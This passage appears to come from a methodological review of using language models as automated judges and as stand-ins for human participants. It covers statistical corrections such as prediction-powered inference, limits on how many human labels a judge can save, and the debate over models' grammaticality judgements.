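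The hostile-post example would probably pass this test too. J is 0.85 in group A and 0.75 in group B, and with 200 human labels from each group, the interval for ΔJ would typically run from about −0.03 to +0.23. ΔJ can even be zero when shared calibration is badly wrong. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 in one group, and the reverse in the other. J is then 0.70 in both. If the true rate is 30% in both groups, the judge's labels give rates of 41% and 31%, and a shared correction increases this false difference from 10 points to 14. Researchers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, which Fiedler also asks them to report.

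### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that doesn't require sensitivity or specificity. It starts with the judge's average over a large set of items and adds its average error on the items that people have labelled:

estimate = average judge label + average of (human label − judge label)

Suppose 30% of posts are hostile, and a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 labels 10,000 posts. It labels about 34% as hostile. People and the judge then both label another 200 posts, and typically people label 60 as hostile while the judge labels 68. The average difference is (60 − 68)/200 = −4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 34% minus 4 percentage points, or 30%.

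The standard error combines the noise from both sets:

SE = √(variance of the errors/200 + variance of the judge's labels/10,000)

The error is −1 for a false alarm (7% of posts), +1 for a missed hostile post (3%) and 0 otherwise. The variance of the errors is therefore 0.10 − 0.04² = 0.0984, and the variance of the judge's labels is 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.2244. These give the corrected estimate a standard error of 0.023, compared with √(0.21/200) = 0.032 for the human labels alone. A researcher without a judge would need about 400 human labels for the same precision. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels, so even a million judge labels would reduce the standard error only to 0.022.

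A later version, *PPI++* (2023), adds a weight λ that determines how much the judge's labels count. If they are useless, λ falls towards zero and the estimate becomes the plain average of the human labels. In our example, the best weight is about 0.73. These are the results for all the methods:

| Method | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 0.032 | 200 |
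| Rate correction | 0.027 | About 280 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.023 | About 400 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 0.021 | About 480 |

To compare groups, the researcher still needs human labels from each group. For the judge whose specificity differed between the groups, the average adjustment is −0.5 points in group A and −7.5 in group B, which gives a corrected rate of 30% for both. Pooling the samples would subtract 4 points from each rate and leave the false difference at 7 points, which is a smaller error than the pooled rate correction produces.

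The weighted version with separate calibration did best in Fiedler's tests. With Mistral Large as the judge, it estimated the difference in mathematics at −0.9 points, with an interval from −8.4 to +5.9 that contained the true value. In biology, it got the direction right but estimated the difference at +14.9 points, far above the true value of +4.8, which fell outside the interval from +5.9 to +23.7. When the judge is this poor, the method relies mostly on the labelled questions, so an unlucky calibration sample may explain part of the error. Fiedler advises weakening the claim in such cases instead of looking for the method with the most favourable result.

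### Correcting a regression

Many studies relate ratings to several things at once, such as a writer's party, the topic and the date. For these, *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) proposes design-based supervised learning. The researcher chooses items for human labelling by lottery and records each item's probability π of being chosen. In its simplest form, the method then gives every chosen item a corrected label:

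corrected label = judge label + (human label − judge label)/π

Items that people didn't label keep the judge's label. The researcher runs the regression on the corrected labels.

Suppose the lottery chooses each post with probability π = 0.1, and the judge wrongly labels a friendly joke hostile (1 instead of 0). The joke's label stays at 1 if the lottery doesn't choose it and becomes 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9 if it does. Over many lotteries, the label averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, which is the human label. Every post's label averages to its human label in this way, whatever mistake the judge makes. The judge's errors therefore don't bias the regression, even if it is wrong more often about one party's jokes, but extreme labels like −9 make the result noisier.

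To reduce this noise, the full method replaces the judge's label with a prediction of the human label, based on the judge's label and other information about the post. The researcher can also vary each post's probability of being chosen for human labelling, for example by choosing half of the posts that contain insults and 5% of the others. This gives more human labels for the interesting cases without biasing the result, as long as the researcher knows every probability and none is zero.

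Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, describe a simpler correction for cases where the rating is the outcome. The researcher regresses the judge's labels on party, then regresses the judge's errors on party in the human-labelled sample, and subtracts the second result from the first. With the hostile posts, both regressions would show a difference of about 7 points, so the corrected difference would be zero. When the rating is an explanatory variable, its errors also distort the estimated relationship in other ways, so the researcher needs a different correction.

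They tested the method on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which trained people had already labelled by topic. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they drew 5,000 bills, revealed the human labels for only 250, and estimated how topics related to facts such as the sponsor's party. They repeated this for several OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini, and for many prompts. The uncorrected regressions were often badly biased, while the corrected 95% intervals contained the right answer about 95% of the time. The corrected estimates also had smaller errors on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone.

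That last result is more encouraging than Baumann and colleagues' finding that corrections prevented false positives but caused researchers to miss many more real effects. The two studies measured different things, and a bill's topic may be easier to recognize than many of the concepts in the 37 tasks. Ludwig and colleagues add that correction reduces the risk of p-hacking, because every model and prompt then estimates the same quantity. But individual estimates still vary by chance, so a researcher could try many judges and report the most favorable result.

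### What the corrections assume

All these methods need a labelled sample that represents the rest of the data, and random selection is the surest way to get one. Suppose a researcher collects equal numbers of hostile and harmless posts. A judge that is 90% accurate on both kinds will mislabel as many hostile posts as harmless ones, so its average error in this sample is zero. Prediction-powered inference would then leave the reported rate at 34%, although the true rate is 30%.

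The rate correction would still give 30%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many posts are hostile. Lee and colleagues consider this an important advantage, but it requires the judge to detect hostile posts equally well in both sets. If the researcher found the hostile posts on a notorious forum, they may be unusually easy to detect, which would make the estimated sensitivity too high. When the judge's errors depend on a known feature, such as text length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the results for short and long texts separately and then combining them.

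The judge also has to stay the same. If the provider replaces the model halfway through a study, the calibration sample describes only the old model's errors. The researcher can still use the human labels to calculate the new model's errors by running it on the same items. Researchers also need one set of human labels for improving the prompt and another for correcting the results, because prediction-powered inference is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data used for the correction, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses.

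Finally, the human labels have to be right. If the human raters also mistake a tenth of group B's harmless jokes for hostility, they will label 37% of group B's items and 30% of group A's as hostile. Even a perfect correction would reproduce this false difference of 7 points, because the corrections estimate only how a particular panel would have labelled all the items. On SummEval, correcting the same judge with the experts' labels and with the crowd-workers' labels could therefore lead to different conclusions about which programs write better summaries.

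### How many human labels a judge can save

Even when all these assumptions hold, a judge may save less work than researchers hope. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied the case where researchers want to know how often a new model gives correct answers. They have reference labels for a random sample of its answers and a judge's yes-or-no verdicts on many more. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased correction based on these data can multiply the value of the reference labels by more than

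1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reference labels. Unlimited judge labels can't raise this maximum. It varies considerably even among judges that are right 90% of the time:

| Case | r² | Most that 200 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| The judge that missed most of the unacceptable answers in a lopsided sample | 0.15 | 237 |
| A new model is right 90% of the time, and the judge is 90% accurate on both right and wrong answers | 0.39 | 328 |
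| 30% of posts are hostile, and the judge is 90% accurate on both kinds | 0.60 | 499 |
| Half of the answers are acceptable, and the judge is 90% accurate on both kinds | 0.64 | 556 |

Dorner and colleagues also proved that r² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the reference labels at least half the time but no more often than the new model is right. The judge can then at most double the value of the human labels. Under this condition, the judge's errors are at least as common as the new model's failures, which the researchers want to count. The first two cases in the table meet the condition, but the other two don't, because the judge's errors are much rarer than either label.

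In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, the best possible reduction in human labels stayed below a factor of two, even in most cases where the judge was stronger than the model it judged. The one exception was leading models from 2024 judging Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but the reduction still stayed below a factor of two when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

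The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, as it may be when the prompt includes a correct solution. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model under test, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Sampling different kinds of question separately can also help a little, though at the frontier it rarely brought the saving above a factor of two.

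The same mathematics applies to rare labels in social science. GPT-4o found that roughly 6.5% of posts on liberal Facebook accounts expressed solidarity with a party. At that rate, a judge that mislabels at least 6.5% of posts can at most double the effective number of human labels. A researcher with 250 human labels could never get more precision than 500 would give, even if the judge labelled every post on Facebook.

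## Machine ratings as evidence about human minds and grammar

Human labels can correct a judge's errors when a study measures something about texts, such as how many posts are hostile. Theories about people pose a different problem. One example is the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help a stranger when others are present. Suppose a researcher describes an accident to a language model a thousand times, mentioning other witnesses in half of the descriptions, and the model offers to help less often in that half. The model may be responding to the situation much as people would, but its training data almost certainly include textbooks that explain the bystander effect and news stories about crowds that did nothing. It might therefore give the same answers even if people didn't show the effect.

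### What stand-ins reproduce

A stand-in is a model whose answers replace those of human participants. An early proposal, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), used new materials to reduce the textbook problem, including a scenario similar to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority figure told participants to give another person electric shocks. The researchers also adjusted their prompts without looking at the results, so they couldn't pick a prompt that gave the result they wanted.

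Later projects tried to imitate particular people. Hullman and colleagues describe one that interviewed 1,000 people and used the interviews to simulate each of them. The simulations predicted a person's answers to a large American survey 85% as accurately as the person reproduced them two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would have matched 68%. This is probably the best evidence for using models as stand-ins for people, but it required a long interview with every participant.

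Most studies give the model only a short description of a person. The largest test of this kind is *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), which compared GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 with people across 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of main effects, but they also produced significant results in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. A significant result from a model may therefore be almost no evidence about people. If both figures came from the same model, a non-significant result would be almost as uninformative, with a likelihood ratio of 0.19/0.17, or about 1.1.

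Even the 81% may be too high to be reassuring. Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* describes a project in which 292 researchers used new or independent data to test findings from 164 published studies. About half of the findings replicated, often with weaker effects. The two projects covered different fields and used different methods, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But if models confirm published findings more often than new human data do, the models may be reproducing the literature, including its mistakes.

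Several comparisons have found that models' answers vary less than people's, which is another cause of the excess significant results. Suppose two groups of 100 people differ by 0.2 points on a rating scale, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The difference is 1.4 standard errors from zero, which isn't significant. If a model reproduces the same averages with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference is 2.8 standard errors, which is significant. Models also tend to exaggerate effects. In two large comparisons, human and simulated effect sizes had correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.85, but the simulated effects were larger on average.

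Models used in place of human participants do worst with groups that are hard to recruit, where researchers might most want to use them. In Cui and colleagues' study, the share of main effects that a model reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. Hullman and colleagues also cite research in which models wrote about what it is like to have a certain identity. The models' texts resembled what outsiders expected of the group more than what its members wrote, as one would expect if the models had learned common descriptions of the group.

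A researcher can test whether a model is repeating memorised findings by making a small change to a familiar scenario that greatly alters its meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reports that such changes produced clear differences between human and model answers, even for Centaur, a model further trained on people's responses in psychological experiments. Tests with new material are rare, however. Among 53 studies that compared models with people, a review found only one that tested predictions about new scenarios against people's own predictions.

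### Assuming equivalence or adjusting with human data

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three ways of using stand-ins, which support different claims:

| Approach | What the researcher does | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that models and people are interchangeable | Shows that they agree in one setting, then uses only the model in a related one | A guess about people that is worth testing |
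| Adjust with human data | Collects human answers for part of the study and uses them to correct the model's answers | An estimate for the population that the human sample represents |
| Explore with the model first | Simulates many possible studies, then runs the promising ones with people | Whatever the human studies show |

The first approach is common. Some researchers have argued, for example, that because models reproduce the main results of trust games, scientists can use them to study human trust more generally. Hullman and colleagues draw on Ludwig and colleagues to show what this would require. The scenarios must not appear in the model's training data, because success on familiar scenarios is weak evidence of success on new ones. The model's errors must also not distort the quantity under study, for example by differing between the groups that the researcher compares.

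Both conditions are hard to check. The models that imitate people best are usually commercial products whose makers don't publish the training data. To rule out distorting errors, a researcher would need to know how people answer, and would then no longer need the model.

Random sampling partly solves the problem of memorisation. A researcher can list every version of an economic game that matters to the study, varying the number of players and the amounts of money, and test a random selection with people. This gives a fair estimate of how well the model predicts behaviour across the whole list, even if it has memorised some versions. The estimate doesn't extend to games outside the list, and a model that predicts well overall can still make errors that distort a particular comparison.

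Adjusting the results with human data, as in prediction-powered inference, avoids these assumptions about the model, but so far it has saved little work. One project combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, and the result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions alone. In another project, on two large surveys, the gain was up to 14%. Better models may raise these figures, though people's inconsistency limits how predictable their answers can be. A sample large enough to estimate the model's errors may also be large enough to answer the question without the model. Even so, Ludwig and colleagues recommend always collecting some human answers, so that simulated participants extend a human sample instead of replacing it.

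### Six fallacies and the case for exploration

The psychologist Lin (2024) argues in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* that the idea of replacing human participants with language models rests on six fallacies. A published version, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, revises the list slightly.

| Fallacy | Example |
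|---|---|
| Equating the prediction of text with human intelligence | Assuming that a model thinks as people do because it writes as they do |
| Treating a model as the average human | Expecting ordinary mistakes from a product that a company has trained to avoid them |
| Interpreting alignment as explanation | Concluding that similar answers come from similar mental processes |
| Anthropomorphizing AI systems | Taking "I would feel guilty" as a report of guilt |
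| Essentializing identities | Assuming that the words "a Muslim woman" in a prompt determine a set of opinions |
| Substituting model data for human evidence | Publishing a finding about people without testing any |

A supporter of replacement could accept much of this list. A market researcher who wants to know which of two slogans people prefer needs only a model that predicts the answer, not one that thinks or feels. Researchers can measure whether a model resembles the average person. In economic tasks, for instance, models often follow the theory of rational choice more closely than people do.

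The fallacy about alignment is the most serious for psychological theories because they are meant to explain why people respond as they do. Two theories may predict the same answers but explain them differently, and a model that produces those answers by a third process supports neither theory.

Lin still considers models useful for role-play and quick tests of hypotheses, as long as researchers check the results with people. Exploration carries less risk because a human study follows, but it saves effort only if the model can tell promising ideas from poor ones. Suppose 10 of 100 possible interventions work. At the highest rates in Cui and colleagues' study, a model would select about 8 of the 10 that work and 75 of the 90 that don't. Only about 10% of its selections would work, the same as if it chose at random. If it selected only 18 of the 90 that don't work, the share would rise to about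 31%.

Small effects, which are common in social science, are the hardest to screen. In one project that Hullman and colleagues describe, simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both failures involved smaller effects. Stand-ins may be more useful for finding unclear survey questions, trying out an analysis plan on artificial data, or choosing which published findings to test again. In these cases, a wrong answer from the model wastes some time but doesn't become a claim about people.

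### Acceptability judgements and minimal pairs

For decades, linguists have asked speakers whether sentences sound acceptable and used these judgements as evidence for the rules of the speakers' grammar. But acceptability and grammaticality can differ. "The old man the boat" is grammatical, because "man" can be a verb and the sentence can mean that old people operate the boat. Many readers reject it at first because they read "the old man" as a unit.

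To isolate one rule, linguists use minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ as little as possible:

- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

In a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer to it. A researcher can ask a model to choose between this sentence and the same sentence with "is", or to judge each one separately. The researcher can also compare the probabilities of the two sentences. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. If a model gives "are" a probability of 0.20 after "The keys to the cabinet" and "is" a probability of 0.05, and the remaining words have the same probabilities in both sentences, the sentence with "are" is four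 times as probable. Researchers often use surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability, so the less probable sentence has the higher surprisal.

### The dispute over grammar

Asking for judgements and comparing probabilities can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked 80 people and three OpenAI models to judge whether English sentences were grammatically correct. The models were two versions of GPT-3 (davinci-002 and davinci-003) and ChatGPT 3.5. People were more accurate, especially at recognising ungrammatical sentences. The models tended to say yes to everything, and they often changed their answers when the researchers repeated a sentence, while people mostly didn't.

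In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct tests more than grammar, because the answer also depends on how the model handles the term "grammatically correct". They wrote a matching sentence for each of the 80 sentences in the study, changing only the relevant grammatical feature, and compared the probabilities the models gave to each pair. The models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability nearly every time, except with centre embedding, as in "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". People also do badly on such sentences, with an accuracy of 47.1%. The difference in surprisal within a pair also predicted how many people accepted a sentence, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci-002 and −0.67 for davinci-003.

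They also questioned the answer key, which marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical even though 43% of participants accepted sentences of this type. The key also marked other sentences wrong for using "themselves" to refer to one person, which some speakers find normal. When a model accepts such a sentence, its judgement may match that of those speakers.

Finally, Hu and colleagues asked the models for judgements again with the exact prompt people had seen, which required one of two letters as an answer. The tendency to say yes disappeared in every model except davinci-002. Both davinci models were still close to chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people by the original answer key. A tendency to say yes therefore doesn't show that a model lacks grammar. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* reports that many of the 16 downloadable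 models tested also favour one answer on factual questions, and that people often favour yes.

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, replied that this comparison used a double standard. People had judged single sentences, while the models only had to favour one sentence of a pair. If probability reflects grammar, they argued, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They looked for the best possible cut-off in Hu and colleagues' data and found that it classified few sentences correctly beyond chance:

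| Method | davinci-002 | davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about single sentences | 59% | 56% |
| Probability of single sentences, best cut-off | 60% | 58% |
| Probability within matched pairs | At or near 100%, except for centre embedding | At or near 100%, except for centre embedding |

In 13 other models, the best cut-off was right 55% to 61% of the time. Leivada and colleagues also found odd replies in the new judgement data, such as "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which Hu and colleagues had counted as the letter C. These replies have a limited effect on the conclusions, because both sides agree that the davinci models judge poorly when asked.

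Leivada and colleagues' doubts about GPT-4 are harder to dismiss. The test sentences were online, and people were discussing them on social media, before Hu and colleagues tested the model. Leivada and colleagues add that a model that outperforms people isn't behaving like them. They say that inferring human-like ability from one successful task is like concluding that a clock works because it shows the right time once.

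### What the probability of a sentence can show

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why pairs and single sentences give such different results. They treat a sentence as the outcome of two things: the message that somebody wants to express, and whether the person makes a grammatical error in expressing it. For a grammatical sentence s and an ungrammatical partner s′ with the same message m, the probabilities are roughly

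P(s) ≈ P(m)

P(s′) ≈ ε × A × P(m)

Here ε is the small probability of an error, and A is roughly constant from pair to pair. It allows for the number of possible errors and for other messages that the faulty sentence might express. The probability of the message cancels out within a pair, so the difference reflects grammar. Between pairs it doesn't cancel. Suppose an error makes any sentence a thousand times less probable:

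| Message | Grammatical version | Version with an error |
|---|---|---|
| A man went to the store | "He went to the store himself": 10⁻⁸ | "He went to the store herself": 10⁻¹¹ |
| Cordelia went to the store | "Cordelia went to the store herself": 10⁻¹³ | "Cordelia went to the store himself": 10⁻¹⁶ |

In each row, the grammatical version is more probable. But "He went to the store herself" is a hundred times as probable as the correct sentence about Cordelia, because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia". No probability cut-off could therefore classify all four sentences correctly, even though this imaginary model is perfectly sensitive to the error.

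Tests on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese mostly fitted this account. GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B, the English models in the study, assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers pooled the sentences, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after adjustments for length and word frequency. Differences in probability within pairs also correlated with differences in human ratings. In English, this correlation was weaker for pairs whose sentences were less alike in meaning, as the account predicts, but the Chinese data showed no clear pattern.

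This largely answers the argument about cut-offs, since a model that had learned the rules perfectly would fail that test too. It doesn't prove that the models have learned the rules, because a model without any grammar would also fail to separate mixed sentences. Evidence that they have learned them must come from the pairs. Leivada and colleagues suggest that grammatical sentences may simply be more common in the training data, which well-designed pairs can test. "Cabinet is" is an ordinary sequence of words, so a model that relied only on neighbouring words would prefer the wrong sentence about the keys.

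The two sides also disagree about what makes a comparison fair. Leivada and colleagues want the same task for people and models, while Hu and colleagues want a task that suits each. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, supports Hu and colleagues' view with the example of a five-year-old, who speaks well but can't explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, likewise seem unable to give explicit judgements. In Lupyan's preliminary tests, the ability to separate grammar from meaning appeared after a little more training on instructions and answers, none of which involved judging grammar. An explicit judgement therefore depends on both what the model has learned about language and how a company has trained it to answer questions.

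### Three conclusions from the same judgement

English speakers accept "Who did you say loves Sue?" but generally reject "Who did you say that loves Sue?" Linguists call this the that-trace effect. Suppose a model also prefers the first sentence. Somebody might draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Conclusion | Evidence that it needs |
|---|---|
| People's grammar contains this rule | Judgements or other behaviour from speakers |
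| A learner can acquire the pattern from text | A model that acquired it from known texts that don't explain the rule |
| This model shows the pattern | Enough test sentences, with a recorded model, prompt and scoring method |

A model's preference for one sentence over another can suggest a hypothesis about people, but only speakers can confirm it, and asking a few dozen of them about a sentence is cheap. Even if a model and people make the same errors equally often, the causes may differ. Limited working memory is the usual explanation for why people find sentences harder with each added layer of centre embedding, but a model might fail on them because they are rare in its training data.

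### Whether text is enough to learn a rule

The conclusion about learning matters because of an old argument, the poverty of the stimulus. It holds that children end up knowing rules for which they have heard too little evidence, so they must be born with some knowledge or bias that guides them. The that-trace effect is an example. Of 11,308 sentences that adults had said to children, 159 had a question word standing for the object of an embedded clause without "that", and two had one with "that". For subjects, 13 sentences lacked "that" and none included it. A child who only noted what adults don't say would have little reason to treat subjects and objects differently.

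It is difficult to calculate what a learner without such a bias would acquire from these sentences. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) considers using language models to find out. The model serves as a proxy for a theory in which children learn language without strong built-in knowledge of grammar, rather than as a theory of the human mind itself. If a model with no such knowledge picks up the rule from a realistic amount of text, perhaps a child could too.

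The training data of the eight models tested ranged from the equivalent of less than a year of a child's language experience to hundreds of thousands of years, assuming that a child hears 30,000 words a day.

| Model | Words or word pieces in training | Equivalent for a child |
|---|---|---|
| Two small models trained on speech to children | 8.6 million | 10 months |
| BabyLM, small version | 10 million | 1 year |
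| Model trained on part of Wikipedia | 90 million | 8 years |
| BabyLM, large version | 100 million | 9 years |
| BERT | 3.5 billion | 320 years |
| GPT-2 | 8 billion | 730 years |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 trillion | 821,250 years |

Besides the that-trace effect, they tested two other rules about questions. One concerns sentences such as "Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved yesterday?" "Which boy" is the object of both "hated" and "loved", so adding another object, as in "loved Ann yesterday", makes the sentence ungrammatical. For each pair of sentences, a model passed if it gave the grammatical next word ("yesterday") even a slightly higher probability than the ungrammatical one ("Ann"). On all three rules, every model except Llama gave the ungrammatical word the higher probability in most pairs.

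Ziv and colleagues conclude that current models do not support the idea that children could learn these rules without a strong bias. Their test, which they call very lenient, is demanding in one respect. In ordinary sentences, an object such as "Ann" follows "Mary loved" far more often than "yesterday" does. A model might have learned that "which boy" makes another object less likely, but not strongly enough to outweigh this difference in frequency. Comparing the same words in a sentence without "which boy" would show whether the phrase had any effect.

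Ziv and colleagues also trained models on real languages and on artificially altered versions, for example with part of each sentence reversed. If general learning ability explains why no human language works like that, the altered versions should be harder to learn. An earlier study had found this with GPT-2 and English. Ziv and colleagues tested English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew, and found that an altered version was sometimes easier to learn than the original.

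Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, had two larger models, GPT-4 and a Llama 3 model, rate sentences from 80 sets in English and Norwegian on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 matched the expected ratings for all the English questions with parasitic gaps, such as "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in?", where "which organization" is also the object of "believed in". Ziv and colleagues' smaller models had failed on this construction too. On sentences like the one about Kim and Mary, GPT-4 matched 83% of the expected ratings in English but only 29% in Norwegian. Johnsen takes the successes as support for the view that grammar emerges from learning and isn't innate.

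That conclusion goes further than the evidence. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than any child encounters, and its later training included human feedback. Its training data may also include linguistics papers that discuss these constructions and mark the ungrammatical examples. Ziv and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why recent versions of ChatGPT seem to handle the that-trace effect. If a model learned the rule from such papers, its judgements would show only that the rule can be learned from an explanation. Johnsen's answer key also lists "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" as ungrammatical, although Johnsen later writes that such sentences should count as well formed.

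### How-possibly and how-actually

Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, distinguish between two kinds of explanation to clarify what a successful model would prove. A how-possibly explanation shows one way something could happen, while a how-actually explanation identifies what really causes it.

Their example of the former is a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of counters sit on a grid, and a counter moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even if counters move only when fewer than a third of their neighbours match, the grid ends up segregated. This undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it doesn't explain why any real city is segregated.

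A language model can undermine a claim in the same way. If somebody says that no learner could acquire the that-trace effect without innate grammar, one credible learner that acquires it without innate grammar is a counterexample. A failure is much weaker evidence, since another model might succeed with the same text. The failures that Ziv and colleagues report are therefore consistent with the innateness argument but don't prove it. They would be stronger evidence if many models with different designs failed in the same way.

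The counterexample must also be credible as a learner in the relevant situation. GPT-4 isn't a credible stand-in for a child, given what its training data may have included. The models in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that limits training data to 100 million words, are better candidates. Suzuki and Sugawara report that some of them did about as well as much larger models on tests of grammar. However, many of the best had been trained on the same text hundreds or thousands of times, which is far more repetition than a child gets.

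A how-actually explanation would require much more. According to Suzuki and Sugawara, the model would have to receive the same kind of input as people, predict their behaviour broadly, and have internal workings that correspond to those of the brain. Current models already fall short on behaviour. When people read sentences like "The old man the boat", they slow down at the point where their first interpretation fails. Word surprisal in a language model predicts some slowing, but consistently less than researchers measure. The evidence from brain scans is disputed. One study found that language models predict much of the brain's response to sentences, but a reanalysis attributed much of that success to simple features such as sentence length and word position.
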